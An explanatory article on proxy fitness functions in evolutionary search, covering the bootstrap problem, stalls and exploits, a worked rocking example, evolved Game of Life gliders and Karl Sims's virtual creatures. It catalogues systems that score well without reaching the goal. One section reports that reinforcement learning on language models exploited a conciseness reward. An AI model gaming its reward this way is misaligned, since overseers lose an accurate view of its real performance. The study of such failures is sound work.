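# Proxy fitness functions that reward intermediate behaviour in evolutionary search

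## Why evolutionary search is guided by a stand-in score

Evolutionary search finds designs, programs or behaviours by automated breeding. A computer scores a population of candidates, keeps the best and varies them to make the next generation. Engineers use it to design robot controllers and optical lenses, among other things, and biologists use it as a laboratory model of evolution. The fitness function is the score that determines which candidates reproduce. In engineering, it is nearly always a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that the search optimises in place of the outcome the designer wants.

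Many proxies reward intermediate behaviour, which falls short of the goal but may lead to it through further changes. For example, a simulated robot that drags itself forward a few centimetres cannot walk, but some of its descendants might. A search for walkers may never get started unless dragging is rewarded, but with that reward the search may never move beyond dragging, or may settle on a trick that scores well without moving the robot forward. Designers of simulated creatures faced this problem in the 1990s, and people who train language models on task scores still face it.

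### One generation, step by step

Evolution needs only copying, variation and selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how a computer supplies all three. The computer copies a data structure that describes a candidate, randomly changes the copy, and uses the fitness function to select parents, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses.

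*Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (Benureau and Tani, 2020) describes a simple experiment that bred gaits for flat, simulated "starfish" robots with six tentacles. Twenty-four numbers describe each gait, giving the strength and timing of the movement in each of twelve muscle groups. A robot's fitness is the distance it covers to the right in 60 seconds. The motors stay off for about the first nine seconds, because a robot dropped onto the floor might otherwise gain distance from the bounce. The five best robots out of 20 then survive, and each produces three children with slightly altered numbers, which brings the population back to 20.

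In an invented example with four robots, two numbers describe each robot: the swing of its legs and the delay between one leg and the next. The two best robots survive.

| Robot | Swing | Delay | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10° | 0.5 s | 12 cm | removed |
| B | 25° | 0.2 s | 30 cm | kept |
| C | 5° | 0.9 s | 7 cm | removed |
| D | 20° | 0.6 s | 21 cm | kept |

The program now copies B and D and changes one number in each copy. B's child swings its legs 28° and covers 34 cm. D's child has a delay of 0.7 seconds and covers only 18 cm. The average distance rises from 17.5 cm to 25.75 cm, although one of the two random changes reduced the distance covered. In the next round, B and its child survive, and D and its child are discarded. The program selects survivors by ranking the four distances and never has any information about legs or balance.

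This scheme has many variations, all of which depend on the score. Some programs also cross two parents, joining the first part of one list of numbers to the last part of another. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008), a survey of work with real robots, concludes that the fitness function is often what limits the quality of the controllers that evolve for complex tasks.

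### Why designers do not score the real goal

*Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2019) separates the objective (a robot reaches the end of a maze) from the objective function (a formula that ranks robots that have not reached it). The two are easy to confuse. It can be unclear which formula to use even when the objective is perfectly clear.

Sometimes the goal can't be measured directly, as with whether an object is a good table. When the computer scientist Peter Bentley evolved tables, the score rewarded separate properties, such as having a flat top, standing up under a load and being light enough to carry. According to Lehman and colleagues, somebody built one of the evolved tables and it stayed in use for nearly two decades. Their collection also describes an evolved lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement,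 but had one lens more than 20 metres thick. The requirements didn't limit thickness, presumably because any optician would have ruled out such a lens.

In other cases the goal is easy to measure but reached too rarely to guide selection. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest. The obvious score is the number of objects at the nest when the trial ends. But the controllers in the first generation are random and cannot steer or recognise an object, so they all score zero and selection among them is random.

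Suppose that one random controller in a billion would deliver an object by luck. A population of 100 fresh random controllers would then produce a success about once in ten million generations. Roboticists call this the bootstrap problem. Selection has no differences in score to act on, so the population drifts in an uninteresting region of the possible solutions, as *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) describes it. One remedy is to favour robots that behave differently from the rest until one of them scores above the minimum, as Mouret and Doncieux did in *Overcoming the bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics using behavioral diversity* (2009). The more usual remedy is to change the score so that it rewards partial progress.

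### Credit for getting part of the way

The clearest experiment on how much partial credit matters comes from biology. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, reported on populations of self-copying computer programs that competed for processing time. A program ran faster, and so left more offspring, if it performed logic operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest operation, EQU, which tests whether two inputs agree at each position, multiplied a program's speed by 32. Eight easier operations multiplied it by factors from 2 to 16.

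EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations were rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded, even though the EQU-only populations tried more variants on average (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million). EQU depended on many instructions working together, most of which had been useful earlier for something simpler. When the simpler operations were not rewarded, selection did not favour keeping those instructions.

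No single easier operation had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues also withdrew the reward for one or two of the easier operations at a time, in 36 combinations, and 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU. This suggests that a score can miss some of the intermediate steps and still work, provided that it rewards enough of the others. This helps designers, who seldom know in advance which steps evolution will take.

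But the experiment had advantages that most engineering problems lack. The computer could check every operation exactly, and a single wrong bit meant no reward. Each organism could also earn each reward only once in its life, so it gained nothing by repeating an easy operation. Robot designers have to use rougher measures of progress. For a robot that should find a lamp, Nelson and colleagues consider one term that rises as the robot gets closer and another that rewards time spent facing the light. Both terms assume that a good route heads towards the lamp throughout. In a building full of walls and corridors that may be wrong, since the way to the lamp can begin by leading away from it. Researchers call a score that misleads the search like this deceptive.

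Suppose a designer wants a robot that avoids obstacles and rewards it for turning whenever its front sensors detect something near. Selection then favours turning when the sensors fire, and whether the robot avoids obstacles depends on how well the designer understood obstacle avoidance. A score that counts only success does not have this bias, but it gives every robot in the first generation a zero. The designer therefore has to reward something other than the goal, and selection will favour that behaviour whether or not it leads towards the goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Theorists have since distinguished several variants of the law.

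### Stalls and exploits

A search guided by a proxy can fail in two quite different ways, and people often mix them up.

An evolutionary search stalls, and stops improving on the real goal, when no small change to its current best behaviour raises the score. For example, a four-legged robot scored by distance might pull itself along on its front legs and cover two metres per trial, when a proper walk would cover ten. Walking requires the robot to lift its body and coordinate all four legs, and a robot that can do only some of this falls over within a metre. Every small change towards walking therefore scores below two metres, and selection removes it. The two metres are real progress and the score measures them correctly, but the search cannot improve on them.

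An exploit is a behaviour that scores highly without achieving the real goal. For example, suppose a robot arm should put blocks into a tray, and a light beam across the mouth of the tray counts the blocks as they pass. If an arm evolves to wave a single block through the beam forty times, it scores 40 while the tray stays empty. The search has not slowed down, so a designer who watched only the score would think it was working well.

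Nelson and colleagues treat a plateau in scores in later generations as the usual sign that the fitness function can no longer distinguish between candidates. A plateau might also mean that the candidates are as good as they can get, and telling which is true takes a comparison, which Benureau and Tani happened to provide. In their ordinary runs, scores rose quickly and then flattened. In other runs, which began with the same sets of gait numbers, the robots started at half size and grew to the same adult body over 2,000 generations. Over 100 pairs of runs, the growing robots ended with significantly better gaits on average. The adult body could evidently do better than the ordinary runs had found, so their scores had flattened before reaching the robot's limit. An exploit doesn't show up in the curve this way, so someone has to look at the behaviour to find it.

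Designers often respond to either failure by adding a bonus or penalty for one particular behaviour. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), for example, a robot that moves less than 10 cm towards its target gets a fitness of zero, so that passive robots cannot take over the population. A robot that moves 9 cm therefore ranks no higher than one that lies still, although it may be the better parent. This may do no harm if many early robots reach 10 cm, but if none do, the rule recreates the bootstrap problem on a small scale. Each bonus added to get a stalled search moving gives candidates another way to raise their fitness without reaching the goal.

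Nobody has a good figure for how common exploits are. The best-known collection is that of Lehman and colleagues, who asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 of them, the work of more than 50 researchers. They sorted the stories into badly specified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, solutions better than anyone expected, and convergence with biology. The accounts are first-hand, which makes them more reliable than the word of mouth by which most such stories had circulated while researchers fixed the bug and moved on. But because the editors picked them for being surprising, the collection is good evidence that such surprises happen in many kinds of system, not of how often they happen. The editors think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. The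 published record will not settle how common exploits are either, because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, most attempts that failed to produce a working controller were probably never published.

### The contrast with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a related method, has much the same difficulty. It trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. An agent playing a video game looks at the screen, makes a move and receives a reward (often zero), perhaps thousands of times in a game. The learning algorithm uses the timing of the rewards to estimate which moves led to them. Evolutionary search usually gets only a single total at the end of a trial. If a robot walks well for twenty seconds and then falls, that total doesn't show that the first twenty seconds were good.

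The single total is easiest to see in evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search that works on one list of numbers at a time. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train neural networks for simulated walking and Atari games. The program makes *n* copies of the current parameters θ, adds random noise to each copy, runs one trial per copy, and then updates the parameters:

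θ_new = θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here εᵢ is the noise for copy *i*, σ sets the size of the noise, α sets the size of the step, and Fᵢ is the total reward from that copy's trial. The update moves the parameters further in the direction of noise that came with a high total. If all the totals are equal, the terms on the right average out to zero and the parameters wander at random, which is the bootstrap problem again. Salimans and colleagues ran into a similar problem in some Atari games, where their randomly altered networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. They had to change the networks before the search could explore properly.

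Evolution strategies use only the total score from each trial, which helps when trials are long. Salimans and colleagues show that in a simple version of reinforcement learning that adjusts the probabilities of single actions, the noise in the learning signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In evolution strategies, the corresponding noise term does not depend on the number of steps.

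The most important choice in designing a proxy is how often a behaviour can earn credit. Suppose an agent receives one point each time it passes a marker. It can earn fifty points by stepping back and forth across the marker fifty times. A fitness function that measures only where the agent ends up gives it nothing for this. The protection comes from measuring the end point, so evolutionary search is still vulnerable if the designer scores a whole trial by adding up points or averaging speed.

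Reinforcement learning doesn't always have a reward at every step either. Developers of language models often give a single reward for a complete answer, based on whether it is correct. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies under these conditions, on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. One model with three billion parameters went from 10.0% correct to 60.5% with evolution strategies, and to 32.5% with the best reinforcement learning run. They also report that when they trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies did not. They think this is because evolution strategies optimise the average score of many slightly different models. If so, evolution strategies should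 protect well against exploits that a small change to the model would break, but less well against exploits that survive such changes.

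## Displacement measured at intervals: moving patterns and back-and-forth motion

To evolve something that travels, a designer has to reduce its whole path to one number. An obvious method is to record its position at regular intervals and add up the distances between successive positions. This takes little computation, and it avoids the bootstrap problem because any candidate that moves at all gets some credit. But a body that moves back and forth without getting anywhere also gets credit.

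### A constructed example

This example is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A body moves along a line, and its position at time *t* is

x(t) = vt + A cos(πt/D)

The first term is steady travel at speed *v*. The second is a rocking motion between +A and −A, with each swing taking time *D*. A program reads the position every *D* units of time. Fitness is the sum of the absolute changes between readings, so a move of 2 to the left counts the same as a move of 2 to the right.

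The readings fall exactly at the ends of the swings, where the cosine alternates between 1 and −1. The changes in position therefore alternate between vD − 2A and vD + 2A. If vD is less than 2A, the backward change has a length of 2A − vD, and two successive changes add up to

(2A − vD) + (2A + vD) = 4A

As long as vD is at most 2A, the drift speed does not affect the score, because drift lengthens each forward swing and shortens each backward swing by the same amount. Once vD exceeds 2A, each pair of swings adds up to 2vD, so extra speed raises the score.

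Let A = 1 and D = 1, and let the trial last ten intervals. A pure rocker, which has no drift, scores 20 and finishes where it began. A plain walker, which moves at v = 0.5 without rocking, scores 5. A rocking walker, which moves at the same speed but also rocks, scores 20 and finishes five units from its start. Because the pure rocker and the rocking walker score the same, selection favours neither over the other.

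Suppose the search has reached the pure rocker, and the body's build limits the swing to 1. Extra speed does not raise the score until it passes 2, four times the speed of the plain walker, and reducing the swing lowers the score. The search therefore stalls. The rocker is also an exploit, so a single behaviour causes both kinds of failure.

### Adding a bonus for getting somewhere

A designer who sees the rocking might add a bonus for any body that finishes at least 4 units from its start. The plain walker finishes at 5 and qualifies, but it scores only 5 for walking, while the rocker scores 20. For the walker to win, the bonus must exceed 15, three times its score for walking.

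But the rocking walker also qualifies. It scores 36, 15 points more than the plain walker, so selection still favours rocking. The bonus is also all or nothing. Covering 4 units in ten units of time takes a speed of 0.4, and a rocker that drifts at 0.3 scores no more than one that does not drift at all. Reaching 0.4 therefore takes either a single large mutation or a chance build-up of smaller ones that do not raise the score. Above 0.4, more speed again adds nothing until it passes 2, so the search now stalls at a speed of 0.4 instead of 0.

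### Changing the measurement

The table compares the bonus with several other ways of scoring the same three bodies.

| Score over ten units of time | Pure rocker | Plain walker | Rocking walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Sum of absolute changes, with a bonus of 16 | 20 | 21 | 36 |
| Net displacement | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Maximum distance from the start | 2 | 5 | 5 |
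| Sum of squared changes | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Sum of absolute changes, read every 2 units | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Net displacement is the distance between the first and last positions. It equals the signed sum of the same changes, so each step back cancels a step forward. The rocker scores zero, and any increase in the walker's speed raises its score.

Maximum distance from the start, which Karl Sims used for simulated swimmers in 1994, also credits a body that travels out and comes back. The rocker keeps 2 points for the width of its swing, however long it rocks. A plain walker slower than 0.2 would still rank below it. Doubling the trial length would halve that threshold to 0.1, so longer trials make this measure safer.

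Squaring the changes keeps the speed from dropping out, since two successive changes then add up to 2v²D² + 8A². But squaring also favours large moves, so the rocker's lead over the plain walker increases to 16 to 1, up from 4 to 1. Giving the rocker a speed of 0.1 adds a tenth of a point, while widening its swing by 0.1 would add 8.4 points.

The last row of the table depends on the rocker's rhythm happening to match the interval between readings. One complete rock, there and back, takes 2 units of time, so a program that reads the position every 2 units always finds the rocker at the same end of its swing and records no movement. But the rhythm can evolve too. A body that takes 4 units for a complete rock would be at opposite ends at successive readings and would score 10, twice as much as the plain walker. A body that takes 4/3 units would give exactly the same readings. Engineers call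 it aliasing when readings are so far apart that different motions produce identical records. More frequent readings do not solve the problem, because they would count the original rocker's back-and-forth travel, which really is 20 units in 10 units of time.

### Gliders and oscillators

Researchers have had the same problem trying to evolve moving patterns in cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update together by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. The best known is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Every cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead after the update.

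Some patterns in the Game of Life, called still lifes, never change. Oscillators change but return to the same state in the same place. The blinker, a row of three live cells, switches between horizontal and vertical at every update. The standard glider, which has five live cells, returns to its original shape after four updates but has moved one cell diagonally. Gliders interest computer scientists because they can carry signals, and Conway and others used streams of them to show that the Game of Life can perform any computation.

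Oscillators are much easier to find than gliders. *Game of Life on Archimedean Lattices* (Guttesen, 2026) applied Conway's rule to six tilings made of mixed polygons. Random search found period-two oscillators within seconds on all six, but gliders were found on only two, even though the project also used evolutionary search and manual editing. A search that rewards activity in general will therefore find many oscillators before it finds a glider.

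### Scoring the angle between movements

Lentz and Espeleta (2023), in *Evolving Mobile Agents in Conway’s Game of Life*, a student course paper, tried to evolve starting patterns that behave like gliders. Their program records the centre of a pattern, which is the average position of its live cells, and compares each movement of the centre with the next. The step score is

step score = 1 − (angle between the two movements) / 180°

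A straight course scores 1 and a complete reversal scores 0. The program also keeps a count *k*, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every step score above 0.95. Over *N* angles the movement score is

movement score = (average step score) × k / (N + 1)

A pattern must keep moving in a straight line to get a high score. Rocking back and forth scores nothing, because a reversal scores 0 and the program skips any three readings in which two positions coincide. The sum of absolute changes, by contrast, rewards the rocker in the constructed example.

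It deals badly with the glider, however. A glider changes shape as it travels, and its centre wobbles:

| Update | Movement of the centre | Angle to the next movement | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.4) | 26.6° | 0.85 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 63.4° | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | 26.6° | 0.85 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 63.4° | 0.65 |

A step score above 0.95 requires a turn of less than 9°, so *k* never rises for a glider measured at every update. Over 100 angles, its movement score is 0.75 × 1/101, or about 0.007 out of 1. If the same glider is measured at every fourth update, it moves by (1, 1) each time, so every step score is 1, *k* rises every time, and the movement score is 1.

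Lentz and Espeleta recorded the centre at every update, so the glider they had in mind earned less than one per cent of the available movement score. An interval of four suits this glider because its shape repeats every four updates. With an interval of ten, its step score would be 0.92, which just misses the bonus. The gliders that Guttesen found on other tilings repeat after 4, 8 or 40 updates, so a designer who does not yet know what will evolve cannot match the interval to the pattern. A long interval is safer because the centre's wobble stays the same size while the distance travelled between readings grows.

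### A rule against still lifes that also caught the glider

The other half of the fitness function compares the number of live cells at each update with the number at the start. A glider should keep a steady size, but so does a still life, and Lentz and Espeleta did not want to reward still lifes. Their program therefore raises the count *k* only when the ratio lies between 0.85 and 0.95 or between 1.05 and 1.2, so a pattern that never changes size gets no bonus because its ratio is exactly 1.

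The standard glider has five live cells in all four of its shapes, so it gets no bonus either. Starting with a different number of cells does not help. A four-cell start that turned into a lone glider would give a ratio of 1.25, and a six-cell start would give 0.83. Both ratios fall outside the permitted bands, and other starting counts would give ratios even further outside them.

A still life, however, can easily qualify. Suppose a starting pattern of 20 cells quickly settles into still lifes with 22 cells in total. The ratio is then 1.1 at every later update, and the growth score is about 0.91. Overall fitness is the average of the movement and growth scores, so this motionless pattern gets about 0.45. A lone glider gets about 0.009 over 100 updates, roughly a fiftieth as much.

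The reported results fit this arithmetic. With a population of 20, Lentz and Espeleta evolved glider behaviour only in runs that bred at least 30,000 children, and the search often settled on still lifes. They attributed this to the similarity between starting patterns that contain gliders and those that contain still lifes. A simpler explanation is that the formula scores many still lifes far above a glider. Lentz and Espeleta also found that the movement score worked well alone and that the difficulties came when they added the growth score.

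Patterns that grew steadily in one direction were, unsurprisingly, easy to evolve, because such growth shifts the centre along a straight line and the angle does not depend on distance. The paper does not report how often each outcome occurred.

### Gliders without any measure of movement

Another student project shows how a sequence of repairs can reach the right pattern without measuring movement. In *Evolving Novel Cellular Automaton Seeds Using Computational Pattern Producing Networks (CPPN)*, Wolper and Abraham described work from 2015 in which small neural networks generated starting patterns for the Game of Life on a 20-by-20 board whose opposite edges were joined.

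The first fitness function rewarded patterns for taking longer to become completely still. A single blinker keeps a pattern from ever becoming still, so the search produced small still lifes with a few blinkers. The second function also rewarded having many live cells at the end. It mostly produced bands of cells that moved up and down the board in waves and could exist only because the board's edges were joined.

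The third function rewarded the time before the board repeated with a period of two and subtracted a penalty for live cells. In 47 of 50 generations, the best pattern ended as a lone glider, although the function did not measure movement. A glider never repeats with a period of two and has only five live cells, so it scores about 0.99. The pulsar, an oscillator with a period of three, also never repeats with a period of two, but it has at least 48 live cells and scores no more than 0.94. The function found gliders because they are very small for patterns that neither become static nor repeat every two generations. It would be a poor way to find gliders in an automaton with small oscillators of period three. Wolper and Abraham wrote openly that they had edited most of their functions to converge on results they wanted to see.

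### Recognising a glider by its shape

Most work on gliders evolves the automaton's rule and uses random starting patterns. In this setting, a program can test for gliders directly. Sapin, Bailleux and colleagues (2004), in *A New Universal Cellular Automaton Discovered by Evolutionary Algorithms*, defined a glider as a pattern that, when evolving alone, periodically returns to its original shape in a different position. An oscillator returns to its original shape in the same position, so the definition distinguishes gliders from oscillators whatever their periods.

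Each candidate rule in this search was a string of 102 bits, one for each arrangement of neighbours it had to distinguish. The program ran each rule on a random scatter of cells and scored it by multiplying the number of gliders that appeared by the number of periodic patterns. A rule with oscillators but no gliders therefore scored zero. Once a rule had gliders, though, doubling its periodic patterns raised the score as much as doubling its gliders. A rule with three gliders and ten periodic patterns would score 30, as would a rule with one glider and thirty periodic patterns.

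This suited Sapin and colleagues' goal of building logic circuits, which also need stationary patterns that absorb stray gliders. In runs of 200 generations, each taking about 20 minutes on a PC of the time, they found several rules that supported gliders. Some produced glider guns, patterns that emit gliders repeatedly, from nearly every random start.

A shape test brings back the bootstrap problem, because a pattern that is almost a glider adds nothing to the score. *Evolving localizations in reaction-diffusion cellular automata* (2007) used a similar measure, the number of gliders divided by the total number of cells, which has the same drawback.

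Ventrella (2005), in *Gliders and Riders*, took a more gradual approach. Simulated particles roll over the automaton, and groups of live cells attract them and carry them along. A particle that gets a smooth ride spreads copies of the local rule to the cells around it. The quality of a ride is

(speed − change in velocity since the last step) / C

where *C* is one cell per update, the fastest that anything can move. Negative values count as zero. A particle moving steadily at full speed scores 1. One that reverses at every step changes its velocity by twice its speed, so its score is zero. The penalty works well against rapid rocking and much less well against slow rocking: a particle that reversed once in ten steps would keep about nine tenths of its score.

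### Measuring displacement in continuous automata

Lenia is a family of cellular automata in which cells take any value between 0 and 1 and patterns look like soft-bodied microscopic creatures. Checking whether a pattern recovers its exact shape is a less natural test here, so researchers measure its centre of mass. Davis and Bongard (2022), in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability*, rewarded displacement of the centre of mass, penalised changes in the average cell value, and severely penalised patterns that vanished. They tested the method on 17 previously described Lenia rules and found gliders in all of them.

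The penalty on average cell value matters. In *Flow-Lenia*, Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2022) optimised ordinary Lenia without it, scoring patterns by the distance between their centres of mass at step 0 and step 400. Every pattern they got was an explosion that spread without limit, presumably because an uneven explosion moves the centre of mass far enough to score. Their version of Lenia conserves total matter, which rules out unlimited growth. Optimising the same score there produced creatures that travelled in a straight line, so changing the simulated world fixed the problem without a change to the fitness function.

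Plantec and colleagues also wanted creatures that could turn. Their fitness function added the distance from step 0 to step 200, the distance from step 200 to step 400, and the angle between the two movements. A creature scores highest if it moves fast, turns through 180° and moves fast in the opposite direction. The best creature they evolved did this periodically. Without the angle term, the function would be the sum of absolute changes from the constructed example with two intervals, and going out and back would score as much as going straight on. They foresaw that a creature could get a large angle by twitching, so the program sets the angle to zero if either movement is too short.

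This is the closest published parallel to the constructed rocker, but it was deliberate. There appears to be no first-hand report of a glider search in which measuring distance at intervals accidentally produced back-and-forth motion. One reason may be that experienced designers choose net displacement or a shape test from the start. The accidents researchers do report mostly involve growth, stillness and the edges of the board.

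### A fitness function repaired after each exploit

The most detailed account of such accidents is Edmond (2026), in *Gliders on Aperiodic Monotilings*. Edmond looked for gliders on the hat and the spectre, two tiles discovered in 2023 that cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat. On these tilings a glider cannot simply recover its shape after a shift, because no shift maps the tiling onto itself. The fitness function had to measure travel in another way:

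fitness = d × (P_inner / P_max)

Here *d* is the farthest ring of tiles that any change reaches, counting outwards from the starting tile. P_max is the largest number of active cells at any time, and P_inner is the largest number before the activity gets halfway to the edge of the simulated patch. Fitness is zero if P_max exceeds a fixed cap. For example, a pattern that reaches ring 48 with 12 active cells throughout scores 48, but if it grows to 24 cells in the second half of the journey, it scores 24.

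Edmond added each part after a search had exploited an earlier version:

- A reward for reaching the edge of the patch favoured patterns that travelled a limited distance and then died, provided the patch was small enough. Edmond replaced it with the distance itself and tested the winners on larger patches.
- The cap on active cells bred patterns that grew too thinly to exceed it. The ratio of P_inner to P_max reduces their score.
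- Some rules switched on cells at the edge of the patch, where tiles have fewer neighbours. Nothing had travelled, yet *d* took its largest value, and it did so on a patch of any size. Edmond therefore rejected any change farther out than a signal from the starting cells could have reached in the time.

The limit on signal speed excludes every pattern that reaches the edge without crossing the space in between, whatever rule produces it, so it is much more general than a penalty for the one rule Edmond caught.

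### Telling a bad score from a search that is too small

Before trying the new tilings, Edmond tested the program on a Penrose tiling, which also never repeats and where a glider was already known. With 96 candidates over 300 generations, the search stalled at about a quarter of the attainable fitness, having found only oscillators and moving patterns that died out.

This looks the same in the scores as a population stuck on rocking. To find the cause, Edmond placed the known glider in the starting population of one run. It scored above everything the other runs had found, so the fitness function ranked the candidates correctly and the search had been too small. With a budget seven times as large, four of six runs found gliders without one being placed in the starting population. In the constructed example, the same check would show that the fitness function was at fault, because a plain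 walker placed among rockers would score 5 against their 20, and a larger search would only find better rockers.

The check needs a known solution, which designers of new systems often lack. On the hat and spectre tilings, Edmond's searches with simpler rules stalled on travellers that died after roughly 30 to 60 rings. A thirteenfold increase in the search budget did not help in the one rule family where Edmond tried it. Richer rules, which let cells respond to more neighbours and more of their states, produced gliders in four of six runs, and the first success took about 1,300 evaluations. The stall came from the kinds of pattern the simpler rules could readily support, so no bonus in the fitness function would have removed it.

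### A loop larger than the patch

One of the two unsuccessful runs with the richer rules produced something close to the rocker on a much larger scale. The run reached full fitness with a pair of moving patterns on the spectre tiling, which passed the tests at 48 and 96 rings but failed at 192. One pattern had entered a closed loop after 92 updates. The other moved out as far as ring 189 and then, after 992 updates, entered a circuit that repeated every 550 updates. Measuring maximum distance from the start credits an oscillator with its widest swing, and this swing was wider than the patch on which the search had measured it.

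To address this, Edmond tested each winner on patches of 48, 96, 192 and 384 rings. Edmond then followed the successful gliders for a million rings, about two million updates, by generating new tiles ahead of them. The gliders kept a constant speed, heading and maximum size throughout. Edmond notes that no finite run can prove that a glider on such a tiling will travel forever.

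## Simulated creatures that circle, fall over or somersault

Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, also scored candidates by how far they travelled, but his were simulated animals with weight, joints and muscles. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows block-shaped creatures that swim, walk, jump, follow a light and compete for a green cube. Another video collects outtakes in which creatures scored well by methods that Sims had not expected. Several of the scoring rules were attempts to prevent such methods.

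Each creature is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a diagram that lists each kind of block, where other blocks attach, and a small control network for each block. The network receives signals such as joint angles and outputs forces that turn the joints. An entry can refer to itself, which repeats a block along the body, so one mutation can reshape every segment of a tail. Because the body evolves with its control networks, a search for walkers can produce a long pole instead of legs if the pole scores better.

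A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for about ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth and refilled the population with their offspring, giving more offspring to parents with higher scores. A run lasted 50 to 100 generations, and 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer. Sims ran many separate searches, inspected the best creatures from each and published a selection, so the published results don't show how often the method produces such creatures.

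### Circling, single pushes and falling over

Sims simulated water by turning off gravity and adding drag, and scored swimmers by their speed. If speed means the length of the path divided by the time, a creature gets as much credit for swimming in circles as for swimming straight. Sims instead used the maximum distance of the centre of mass from its starting point. Suppose a swimmer moves at 1 metre per second for ten seconds while turning at a constant rate:

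| Total turn | Length of path | Maximum distance from start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 10 m |
| Quarter circle | 10 m | 9.0 m |
| Half circle | 10 m | 6.4 m |
| One circle | 10 m | 3.2 m |
| Two circles | 10 m | 1.6 m |

Turning less raises the score, so small mutations can gradually straighten a circular path. A rule that gave zero only to full circles would have been all or nothing, like the bonus in the rocker example.

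A swimmer can also push off once and glide. If drag grows with the square of speed, a body that starts at speed v₀ covers this distance in time *t*:

distance = (1/k) × ln(1 + k v₀ t)

Here *k* is the strength of the drag. The body covers most of the distance early because it slows down quickly. Sims therefore gave more weight to velocities in the final phase of the trial. The table uses invented figures: *k* is 1 per metre, the push gives the body a speed of 4 metres per second, and the last five seconds count three times.

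| Swimmer | First 5 s | Last 5 s | Plain distance | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single push | 3.04 m | 0.67 m | 3.71 | 5.05 |
| Steady, 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Steady, 0.2 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The weighting ranks the faster steady swimmer above the glider, but the slower steady swimmer still ranks below it. The first creatures to repeat a stroke are likely to be slow, so selection may remove them before faster descendants evolve.

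Sims scored land creatures by their average horizontal speed. Lehman and colleagues recount that the first winners were tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further. When a thin pole 4 metres tall tips over about its foot, its centre of mass moves 2 metres sideways, an average of 0.2 metres per second over a ten-second trial. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A creature can grow taller through a change in one dimension of a block, but crawling requires several joints to work together.

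To prevent this, Sims let each creature collapse before scoring began, running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass stopped sinking. Removing friction matters because a falling pole moves its centre of mass sideways by pushing against the ground. On a frictionless floor the foot slides away, the centre of mass drops straight down, and the creature starts the trial with no forward speed.

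A tower with a wide foot would stay upright through all this, but its muscles could still topple it once scoring began. In the contest for the cube, Sims also started each creature behind a slanting plane, which forced taller creatures to start further back. Some creatures still evolved to reach for the cube while falling forward onto it. This is arguably a fair tactic in a race for a cube, but it would be an exploit in a test of walking.

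With these rules, Sims evolved swimmers that paddled, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. The walkers shuffled, hopped or pulled themselves along like inchworms. Some moved forward by wagging an appendage in the air and rocking back and forth, so rocking can also be part of a working gait.

### Jumpers that turned upside down

Peter Krcah later used a different simulator to breed creatures to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally tall towers that never moved. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, the jumper scores 14.5 cm, while a motionless tower 30 cm tall scores 15 cm.

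Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. The base of a motionless tower never rises, so towers no longer scored anything. But some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumpers. Krcah watched them and saw that they were falling over instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

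Sims had scored jumpers by the maximum height reached by whichever part was lowest at the time. The table compares the three measures. The jumper's figures are Krcah's. The other two bodies are invented, and the pole's length was chosen to give a tenfold score.

| Creature | Highest centre of gravity | Highest position of the block that started lowest | Greatest height of the lowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
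| Jumper, 15 cm tall | 14.5 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| Motionless tower, 70 cm tall | 35 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Top-heavy pole, 70 cm tall, that somersaults | 60 cm | about 70 cm | 0, unless the whole body leaves the ground |

Krcah's repair eliminated the towers, but tall bodies kept their advantage because they could gain under the new score by turning over, instead of by starting high as they had under the first. Turning over can lift one chosen block a long way while another part of the body rests on the ground. Under Sims's measure, a creature gets credit only while every part of it is in the air.

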